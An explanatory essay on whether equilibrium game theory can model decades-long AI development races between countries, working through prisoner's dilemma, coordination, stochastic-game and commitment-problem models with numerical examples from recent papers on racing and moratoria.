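# Whether equilibrium analysis applies when players and payoffs change over decades

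## What an equilibrium model holds fixed

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists apply it to firms setting prices, and political scientists to states choosing whether to arm. Newer research applies it to companies and governments choosing how fast to develop artificial intelligence while their rivals make the same choice. A modeller usually specifies who decides, what each can do and how much each values every possible result, then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

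Equilibrium analysis takes the list of players and their aims as given. AI development may go on for decades, and in that time companies appear and fail, governments change hands, the technology alters what winning is worth, and legislatures rewrite the law. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about such a period from an equilibrium found for a fixed set of players and aims.

### Players, actions and payoffs

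*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004), a chapter of a standard textbook, defines a game by its set of players, the set of actions available to each player, and each player's preferences over combinations of actions. A payoff is a number that represents a preference. In the simplest games only the order of the numbers matters, so payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the numbers matter too, because players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

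A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. John Nash developed the idea as a graduate student at Princeton between 1948 and 1950. Some games have many Nash equilibria.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a single equilibrium. In Osborne's version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Each suspect does better by informing whatever the other does, because informing means going free instead of serving one year if the other keeps quiet, and serving three years instead of four if the other informs. So both inform and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had kept quiet.

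A coordination game has at least two equilibria, and each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of two people who want to meet at a stadium with three gates and do not care which gate they use. Both going to the same gate is an equilibrium, so there is one for each gate. In other coordination games, one equilibrium is better for everybody, but the players can still get stuck in the worse one.

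The same arms race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on how each country ranks being the only one with bombs against neither country having them. On Osborne's account, it is a prisoner's dilemma if each country's favourite outcome is to have bombs while the other has none. If bombs are so expensive that a country would rather not build them as long as its rival refrains, it is a coordination game, and mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria.

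### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model of this type at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline path and an accelerated path, which is faster and gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same moment, with the same information and the same view of the stakes. Exactly one of them then develops AGI.

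The winner receives A and the other country receives B, which is still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the shared harm from a riskier AGI, which includes misuse, loss of control over the system and instability between great powers.

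Abraham and colleagues don't assign values to the symbols, so this example uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3 for illustration. If both countries stay at baseline, each gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c, or 7.6 − c, and its cautious rival gets 4.4 − c. Each cell below lists Country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
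|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 4.4 − c, 7.6 − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7.6 − c, 4.4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

Suppose c = 1. A country gets 6.6 from accelerating and 6 from caution if its rival is cautious, and 5 from accelerating and 3.4 from caution if its rival accelerates. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever it expects of the other, and both get 5 when they would have preferred the 6 from mutual caution.

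If c = 2, accelerating against a cautious rival yields only 5.6, so a country that expects its rival to be cautious does best by being cautious too. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is still better, with a payoff of 4 compared with 2.4 for caution. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, so the race is now a coordination game.

The switch happens where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B). The first bracket is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. Here the product is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so moving c from 1.5 to 1.7 changes the kind of game. Starting from c = 1, the dilemma also disappears if A drops below 7, if B rises above 5, or if x rises above 0.375. All these quantities combine things that nobody knows how to measure on a common scale, so it's hard to see how anyone could say with confidence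 which side of the line a real race is on.

In the table, once its rival accelerates, a country bears the shared cost c whether or not it accelerates too, so c doesn't affect its choice. Caution only lowers its expected winnings by 1.6. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium at c = 2, at c = 20 and at any higher value. In this model, a growing fear of catastrophe makes mutual caution possible but never rules out mutual acceleration.

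Other writers dispute which game describes the AI race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that label for a classic nuclear arms race but rejects it for AI. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, draws on a 2026 paper about superintelligence by Roussel and colleagues. It argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the rival does, and that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest. It treats the question of whether those conditions hold today as separate.

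### Time without change

Osborne writes of games like the one above, "Time is absent from the model." An action can be a long, detailed plan, but the players choose it once and for all. Osborne prefers to interpret a Nash equilibrium as a steady state. People play the same game many times against different opponents, learn from experience what opponents typically do, and at some point have no reason to behave differently. The theory does not specify how they reach that point or how many rounds it takes.

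That reading fits buyers and sellers in a market much better than it fits a single race to AGI, which nobody has run before. Alternatively, we can assume that players know each other's preferences and work out what rational opponents will do. This is enough to predict their choices at c = 1, because accelerating is best whatever the other country does. It is not enough at c = 2, because each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, and rationality alone does not determine what it should expect. The lack of experience is therefore a bigger problem for the analysis when c is above 1.6 than when it is below.

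The standard way to model time is the repeated game, in which players face the same game (the stage game) every round and remember what happened in earlier rounds. Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period relative to this one, so a payoff of 6 two periods from now is worth 6δ² today.

Repetition can rescue cooperation. Consider the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, works out how patient the players of a prisoner's dilemma must be for this to be an equilibrium, and the method carries over to the race. Pretend for a moment that the two countries play the c = 1 game every year. A country that stays cautious gets 6 every year. A country that breaks ranks gets 6.6 once and 5 in each year after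 that. Staying cautious is at least as good when

6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6.6 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which works out at δ ≥ 0.375. That isn't a demanding level of patience, provided that the other side notices quickly. If a country could accelerate in secret for ten years before its rival responded, the relevant weight would be δ multiplied by itself ten times, and even a fairly patient δ of 0.9 gives only 0.35. Cooperation would then fail.

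Cooperation also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of course notes, gives the argument. In the final round there is no future cooperation to preserve, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Patience can sustain cooperation only when there is no known last round. Even then it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium of the endless game.

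A standard repeated game also holds the players, their available actions and their payoffs fixed. The players face the same stage game every round, whatever they did before, and only their memory of earlier rounds changes. Abraham and colleagues reject this model for AGI because they treat AGI's arrival as a one-time event that ends the contest. They add a multi-period version in which AGI may arrive in any round.

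### Four kinds of change

Over several decades, the payoffs and capabilities in a contest can change, and so can the players, their goals and the rules. The race model works much better for some of these changes than for others.

Equilibrium analysis best handles changes in **payoffs and capabilities**. If AGI turns out to be more lucrative for the country that gets it first, A rises. If latecomers can copy it cheaply, B rises. Better safety methods lower c, and x falls if cutting corners starts to gain more speed. Economists compare the equilibria before and after such a change, a method they call comparative statics. The 1.6 threshold is an example.

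Even this model has no parameter for some changes. It gives the two countries equal chances whenever they choose the same path, so representing a country that is ahead requires replacing the 0.5. The cost c is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications, and relaxing it can change the equilibria. Suppose c is 1 for everybody when one country accelerates but 3 when both do. Each country then gets 3 if both accelerate, while a country that is cautious alone gets 3.4, so each country's best reply is the opposite of what its rival does. In the equilibria of this game, which theorists call chicken, one country races and the other holds back.

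The model also assumes that both governments agree about the numbers. If one government comes to believe that c is 2 while the other still believes it is 1, and each knows the other's view, both still accelerate. The government that believes c is 1 accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried government accelerates because it expects this.

**Who plays** is fixed by the layout of the table, which has room for only two countries, and no symbol represents it. Adding a third country would require a larger table and two probabilities in place of x, one for a lone accelerator against two cautious rivals and another for a lone cautious country against two accelerating ones. The model also relies on the assumption that countries direct their companies. If a company grew strong enough to ignore its government, the list of players would be wrong even if the number of countries stayed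 the same.

**The players' preferences** are harder to place. A government that loses interest in national prestige will value winning less, which could be recorded as a fall in A. But A could also fall because the technology had become less useful, so a fall in A alone doesn't show whether the world or the government's preferences changed. Other changes in preference can't be expressed through A, B or c at all. Osborne's textbook chapter has an exercise in which each player adds a fraction α of the other player's payoff to its own. In the race with c = 1, this makes mutual caution an equilibrium once α exceeds about 0.23. Hostility has the opposite effect. At c = 2, a country that counts just over a tenth of a rival's loss as its own gain will accelerate against a cautious rival, which restores the dilemma.

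Osborne and Rubinstein make a similar point about guilt. If players dislike defecting against someone who cooperates, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of what looked like a prisoner's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a sum between $180 and $300, both receive the lower sum, and whoever named the higher one pays $5 to the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name $180, but of some 21,000 game theory students who answered, 22% named $180 and 43% named $300. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that, as with guilt, most people may care about more than the money. That seems plausible, but a modeller who may revise the preferences after seeing the behaviour can defend almost any equilibrium, and would have many chances to do so over decades.

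**The rules** cover who moves when, what each player may do and what follows from it. The order of moves can decide the outcome, even though it has no symbol in the model. If Country 1 chooses first and in public when c = 2, Country 2's best reply is to copy it. Country 1 then faces a payoff of 6 from caution and 4 from acceleration, so it picks caution, which rules out the worse equilibrium. At c = 1 the same change makes no difference, because Country 2 accelerates whatever Country 1 does.

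Modeling a law or treaty that fined any country for accelerating would require a new term, s, subtracted from the accelerator's payoff alone. With c = 1, a fine above 0.6 makes mutual caution an equilibrium, and a fine above 1.6 makes caution best whatever the rival does, which no increase in the shared cost c could do.

Adding an action to a game means adding a row or column to its payoff table. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper on the United States and China, begins from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Abraham and colleagues' table has no row or column that represents sabotage.

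### Four views of the problem

So the race model can account for some changes but cannot represent others, and over decades all of them are likely to happen, often together. Does equilibrium analysis still apply when the players and payoffs it takes as given are changing?

One view is that a simple fixed model is good enough, because it isolates the incentive that matters and anyone can solve it again when a number changes. Another is that the game should include change by treating the players' current capabilities as a state that their actions and chance alter from one period to the next. A third view uses equilibrium to explain why behaviour is stable in the short run, and history to explain how that behaviour slowly weakens or strengthens the conditions it depends on. The most sceptical view is that the main thing to explain is who the players are and what they want, so a model that assumes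 both leaves out most of the subject.

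## The view that simple fixed models are good enough

A deliberately simple model of a race between two countries is meant to show what pushes them towards racing, what pushes them towards restraint, and what would have to change for them to choose differently. It is not meant to forecast the 2040s. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes game theory as building simplified models that include only the variables relevant to the problem. By that standard, a model of the choice governments face now can leave out changes over the next thirty years.

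If circumstances change, the analyst solves the model again. With comparative statics, the analyst changes one parameter and holds the others fixed, which shows the direction of the effect even when nobody can measure the quantities. In the two-country race, a treaty that guaranteed the loser a share of AGI's benefits would raise B, the loser's payoff, so restraint would become possible at a lower level of fear. That conclusion holds for any values the model allows, and it will still hold in 2045 if the race still has this form. It may be all that a government needs to choose between policies this year.

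### Adding one factor at a time

An analyst can also add features to a game one by one and see how the equilibrium changes. Root does this for the United States and China. The first game ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Root then adds the decisive "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each of these strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The last addition, cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation, could instead create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

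The result for repetition is surprising, because patience can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The effect can reverse if any round might be the last. If a rival might soon have a decisive weapon or strike first, future cooperation is worth less, and the threat to withdraw it is a weaker deterrent. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on the game's other features, and a sequence of small models is a good way to discover this.

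### Putting a price on catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues use a single game to study when a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) serves a state's own interest, and look for the point at which the game's equilibrium changes. They define ASI as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes all). Both states lose C if control of the ASI is lost, which has a probability of 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. The paper bases the 15% on expert surveys, but no survey reports that figure directly. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when σ, the uncertainty about the technology, is small.

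If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing is therefore better than pausing if C is below about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, and it lowers the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%. In that case, pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

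For equal states, the race is the only equilibrium when C is below 1.6, and the mutual pause is the only one when C is above 8.9. In between, both are equilibria, and the states face a coordination game. If one state leads by 0.2 on the paper's scale and C = 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway.

The paper's formulas give these thresholds for equal states under other assumptions:

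| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize and more uncertainty both favour restraint, as Roussel and colleagues emphasise. But the size of the effect depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows how to measure. Doubling it cuts the cost at which a state would pause against a racing rival by three quarters. Other changes can move the thresholds in opposite directions. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, lowering the risk from racing from 15% to 5% raises the threshold against a pausing rival to 2.9 but lowers the one against a racing rival to 5.2, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

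### Which game is the AI race?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* varies the probability of catastrophe but holds its size fixed. If neither side builds ASI, both get a payoff of 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, the builder gains as much as the other side loses. If both build, each has an even chance of building it first.

Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Building while the rival holds back yields (1 − p) − 9p, which is positive when p is below 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. A stag hunt is a coordination game in which both players prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to hold back alone. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%.

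The post replies to, among others, Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. The model is very small, but it seems useful because it shows that an apparent disagreement about whether states can cooperate is at least partly about how bad catastrophe is relative to how good victory is.

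The post also finds, correctly, that the harm from losing has no effect on where the switch happens. But it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. With the payoffs above and p at 20%, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, that threshold rises to 71%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, fears that a country months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently. In this model, that fear doesn't turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the better equilibrium much harder to reach.

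Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a far gloomier conclusion with another two-player game, in which the players choose when to deploy AGI. Each is ready to deploy first once leading is worth as much as following. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so its size doesn't affect that comparison. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment, but it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range in which rational players deploy even though the expected value is negative. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings don't stop the race either. Sharing the prize can, and so can a large enough liability that falls on the deployer alone, much as a fine on the accelerating country could in the two-country race.

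These models disagree about what one side's restraint achieves while its rival keeps racing. In the LessWrong post and in Abraham and colleagues' race, it does not reduce the danger, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it lowers the risk by 2.7 percentage points, and a high enough C makes even that reduction worth pausing for. But the risk falls only because a state that pauses alone still reaches ASI first 18% of the time, which is odd for a moratorium. If pausing alone meant certain defeat, racing would be the best response to a racing rival at every value of C, though the mutual pause would still become an equilibrium at a C of about 2.3. The models therefore give stronger support to the claim that fear can make restraint possible than to the claim that it can end a race.

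Even the more robust claim holds only if the rival might choose restraint. Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent accelerates by default. A government that believes it is in such a race need only consider the payoffs against an accelerating rival.

There may also be no single game to identify. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same two governments could face all three in one year.

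Defenders of small models can fairly point out that a few lines of algebra are enough to find the assumption behind each disagreement, which would be much harder with a large simulation. But the disagreement also weakens their claim that a simple model at least gets the direction of an effect right. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that the direction can reverse even within a single model. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on the risk of doom, however, changes sign at a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An industry could cross that threshold over a decade, and a policy that had reduced the risk would then increase it.

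### What happens between two equilibria

Comparative statics compares two equilibria, but which equilibrium the players reach can depend on how the parameters got to their current values. Suppose that C rises slowly from 1 to 10 for two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and that each state responds only to what the other is currently doing. Both states race at first. Once C passes 1.6, a mutual pause is also an equilibrium, but neither state gains by pausing alone, so they keep racing until C reaches 8.9 and then pause. If C later falls, they keep pausing until it drops below 1.6. At C = 5, they therefore race if C has been rising from 1 and pause if it has been falling from 10, although every parameter is the same.

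This complicates Roussel and colleagues' hopeful reading of recent history. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. In their model, raising that harm from 1 to 5 makes a moratorium possible but gives neither state a reason to begin one. They recognise that the outcome in this middle range depends on diplomatic trust and on how states signal their intentions, but the model has no parameter for either.

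The calculation also does not include time, so it gives the same answer whether C rises in a month or over thirty years, and whether governments need a week or a decade to change course.

Fixed models also miss the effects of foresight. Suppose both states expect a moratorium to begin in two years and to preserve their relative positions while it lasts. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states that both pause each have a 50% chance of winning, but a lead of 0.2 raises a state's chance to 88%. Each state would therefore have a strong reason to build such a lead before the pause, which would intensify the race. An analyst who solves the model once for today and once for two years from now will find a race followed by a pause but miss the acceleration in between, because each solution treats that date's choice as the only one the states will ever make.

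### What the authors concede, and what depends on it

The modelers acknowledge most of these limitations. Abraham and colleagues concede in their RAND report that their model doesn't capture the full complexity of present-day racing. Roussel and colleagues list seven assumptions that later work could relax, and guess at the effect of relaxing several of them.

They assume that the states choose only once. With repeated moves, they expect that pausing would be rational only until a state gained less from further safety work than from pre-empting its rival. Their central result would then support a temporary delay rather than an open-ended moratorium. They restrict the model to two states because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated, and they expect more players to shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational. The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 are therefore probably too low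 for a world with several serious contenders, although a higher C might still favour restraint.

The assumption of a common C matters most for their forecast. As in the two-country race, one unworried government can be enough to keep both racing, so a moratorium depends on the state that is less afraid. Most of the evidence that fear is rising does not come from that state. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. The declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year is more relevant because it reflects the views of governments. But a government can agree that a risk exists without ranking it above the loss of geopolitical supremacy. Roussel and colleagues also note that a ruling party that faces elections every four years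 may not act on its country's long-term interest.

The LessWrong post and Roussel and colleagues both assume that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a misaligned AI built by the loser could also cause one, a possibility raised in the discussion under the post, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium over a range of high probabilities of doom. The post's result that mutual racing is always an equilibrium unless doom is certain would then no longer hold. One of the most pessimistic conclusions in this literature therefore depends on an assumption about what happens after the race.

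Defenders of simple fixed models can reasonably answer these complaints by pointing to the drawbacks of a more complex model. Roussel and colleagues warn that additions can make a model opaque and narrow its application. Additions also require more values that are hard to establish. Their game already needs values for W, C, σ, the capability gap and the risk from racing. To let the gap change over time, a modeller would also need to know how fast racing widens it, how fast a paused state falls behind, how likely ASI is to arrive each year and how much each government cares about the future. Nobody can measure those either, and with so many free numbers a modeller could produce almost any history.

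That is a strong argument against trusting a richer model's numerical output, but a weaker one for leaving change out, because omitting a quantity also amounts to guessing its value. A fixed model assumes that the capability gap stays constant and that governments act as if they expected nothing to change. Those assumptions may do little harm when a decision plays out within a year or two, but they are among the least plausible ones for a moratorium lasting decades.

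## The view that change can be written into the game

In a stochastic game, players can anticipate changes in their circumstances and help cause them, which they cannot do in a fixed model that an analyst solves again after each change. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 for two players with directly opposed interests, and economists later used them to study industries in which firms grow, shrink, enter and leave. On this view, a contest that lasts for decades is a single long game, and an equilibrium gives each player a plan for every situation that might arise.

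### How a stochastic game works

A stochastic game has a state, which describes everything about the present situation that affects payoffs now or later. In a technology race, the state might be each country's capability. In every period the players observe the state, choose their actions and receive payoffs that depend on both. The probability of moving to each possible next state, called a transition probability, depends on the current state and the players' actions. A repeated game is the special case with only one state.

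To choose well, players need to know what it is worth to be in each state. The value function gives this number for each player:

V(s) = u(s, a) + δ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here u(s, a) is the player's payoff this period in state s when the players choose actions a, and δ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, so the sum is the average value of next period's state. An action is a best reply if no other action would make the right-hand side larger, given what the other players do.

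Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed the concept of Markov perfect equilibrium in the late 1980s. In such an equilibrium, players' choices depend only on the current state and are best replies in every state, including states the players never expect to reach. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

The race before a moratorium is a good example of what a fixed model misses. Suppose two equal countries expect a moratorium next period that will freeze their positions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country's chance of winning during a mutual pause is 50% if the two are level, 88% if it leads by 0.2 and 12% if it trails by 0.2. If the prize is worth 1, these probabilities are also the values of next period's three states. Suppose also that racing this period costs 0.1 and gives a country a 50% chance of advancing by 0.2, and that δ is 0.9. A country that races against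 a cautious rival then gets 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5) − 0.1, or about 0.52. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, with Country 1's listed first.

| | Country 2: hold back | Country 2: race |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: hold back | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.28, 0.52 |
| Country 1: race | 0.52, 0.28 | 0.35, 0.35 |

The expected moratorium makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody could keep a lead into the next period, racing would only lower a player's payoff by 0.1.

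An analyst can solve a game with a last period by working backwards from that period. If there is no last period, the values and the strategies have to be consistent with each other. The usual method is to guess the values, find the best replies, recalculate the values and repeat until they stop changing. With finitely many players, states and actions, and with discounting, the game always has at least one equilibrium and often has several.

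Markov perfect equilibrium excludes grim trigger because players can respond only to the current state, which doesn't include a past defection that left everyone's capabilities unchanged. This can be an advantage. In Maskin and Tirole's account of price wars, a firm cuts its price to win back customers, which they consider more realistic than the usual account, in which it does so to punish a rival. But Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that the restriction also excludes self-enforcing agreements, which they think were essential in past arms competitions.

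### Players who come and go

In *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, Ericson and Pakes (1995) allowed the number of players to change by making the list of active firms part of the state. Each firm has a level of efficiency or product quality, and the state records how many firms are at each level. An active firm compares the value of staying with what it could get by closing down. If it stays, it decides how much to invest, and luck determines whether the investment works. A potential entrant compares the cost of entry with the value of being a new firm in the industry as it currently stands.

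On this view, a merger wave or a string of bankruptcies doesn't require a new model. The equilibrium already specifies what firms do when the industry has ten firms and when it has two, and how likely it is to move from one to the other. Firms also anticipate possible entry, so an incumbent may invest more because a newcomer might arrive.

Still, the modeller must know what kind of newcomer to expect. Entrants have known costs, start at a known level and want profit, like existing firms. The modeller would have to think of any new kind of goal before including an entrant that had it, and including it would multiply the number of states, which already grows very quickly. Ten firms with ten possible levels each can be arranged in ten billion ways, or 92,378 if it doesn't matter which firm is at which level.

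### A race that could end in any round

The multi-period race that Abraham and colleagues added to their RAND report is about as small as a stochastic game can be, with one state before AGI and one after. In each round before AGI, the two countries choose the baseline or the accelerated path. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and the countries receive interim returns from incremental progress and play another round. Otherwise, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot race and the game ends. Each country's interim return is C if both choose the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone gets F.

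Suppose each country ignores past behaviour. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The second bracket on the left is what a country gains by accelerating alone if AGI arrives in this round. The right-hand side is what it loses by accelerating alone if AGI doesn't arrive. The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds of arrival. With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, the gain is 0.6. If C − F is 0.2, the odds of arrival must be below one to three, so mutual caution holds only while p is above 0.75. The average wait for AGI is 1/(1 − p) rounds, so mutual caution requires an expected wait of more than four rounds.

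In the one-shot race, the same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma. The wait for AGI makes cooperation possible here because caution earns more than acceleration until AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier. But that holds only if C is larger than F, and a country that accelerates may well have better products to sell in the meantime. If F is larger than C by 0.2 and c is 2, mutual caution holds only while p is below two thirds, meaning that the countries expect AGI within three rounds. A longer wait then gives them more time to profit from abandoning caution. Nobody has measured C or F, so it isn't clear whether longer timelines would make cooperation easier or harder.

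Abraham and colleagues also consider grim trigger. If interim returns don't depend on what the countries do, and the other values stay as before, the threat of permanent acceleration sustains caution when p is at least 0.375. This matches the minimum discount factor in the ordinary repeated race, because the probability that the race continues plays the same role as the discount factor.

The model keeps p constant, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. An expected fall in p can undo agreements that depend on threats. Suppose everyone knows that p will fall from 0.9 today to 0.3 in ten years and stay there. Once p drops below 0.375, grim trigger no longer works and both countries accelerate. As in a repeated game with a known last round, cooperation then unravels back to the present, so the agreement fails today even though a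 constant p of 0.9 would easily sustain it. With C − F = 0.2, caution that depends on interim returns survives until p actually reaches 0.75, because a country's choice in one round doesn't affect the next.

The model includes time and chance, but it is limited because capability doesn't accumulate. Acceleration affects who gets AGI but not when it arrives, and a country that accelerates for ten rounds starts the eleventh no further ahead.

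### When foreseen change prevents a bargain

Political scientists found a more general version of this problem in the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when they could divide what is at stake and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger may be unable to credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

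Suppose an older power and a rising power must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. The older power has an 80% chance of winning this year, so it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from fighting. By next year, its chance of winning will have fallen to 20%. The rising power could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting over the second prize, so it won't accept less. That leaves the older power at most 0.3 next year. Even if the rising power gives up all of this year's prize, the older power gets only 1.3 from peace, so it attacks.

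Both sides would prefer a deal in which the older power received all of this year's prize and 0.6 of next year's. The older power would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the rising power would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. But next year the rising power will have no reason to hand over the 0.6.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several explanations of war that had seemed distinct. In the example, if the older power's chance of winning fell only to 60%, that power could expect up to 0.7 next year. Peace would then be worth up to 1.7 to it, and the two sides could reach a deal.

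This is probably the best argument for writing change into the game. An analyst who solved each year of the example separately would find a peaceful division in both years, because within a single year there is always a split that both sides prefer to fighting. The war happens only because the countries anticipate the next year, so comparative statics can't reveal it, however precise the analysis.

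### Agreements that keep the gap constant

Stafford and Trager look for agreements in a technology race that can last through such shifts. Two countries have AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. Research lowers a country's payoff by 1 each period. It may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery beyond what the leader already knows might be transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. The leader can also share older discoveries.

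In one model of the race to transformative AI, the leader and the laggard can make a pact. The laggard gives up research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently. Under the pact, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets free technology, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

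Stafford and Trager find that when everyday AI advances bring small benefits, a pact is easier if the laggard is further behind. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the benefits are larger, the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is, and the leader may see little reason to buy off a rival that has almost no chance of winning. If the stakes of TAI are also high, a pact may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

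In their illustration, each country has a 40% chance of a discovery in a period when it does research, one in ten frontier discoveries is TAI, and losing the race lowers a country's payoff by 4 per period. The pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. When the loss falls to 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would now give up TAI even if it were just behind, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share in order to avoid one. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation possible, the opposite of the effect a bigger prize appears to have in the simple two-country race.

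That opportunity might not last. If both countries do research and each has a 40% chance of discovery per period, the gap changes in 48% of periods, so a gap of two lasts about two periods on average. A longer negotiation could easily finish after the deal had become impossible.

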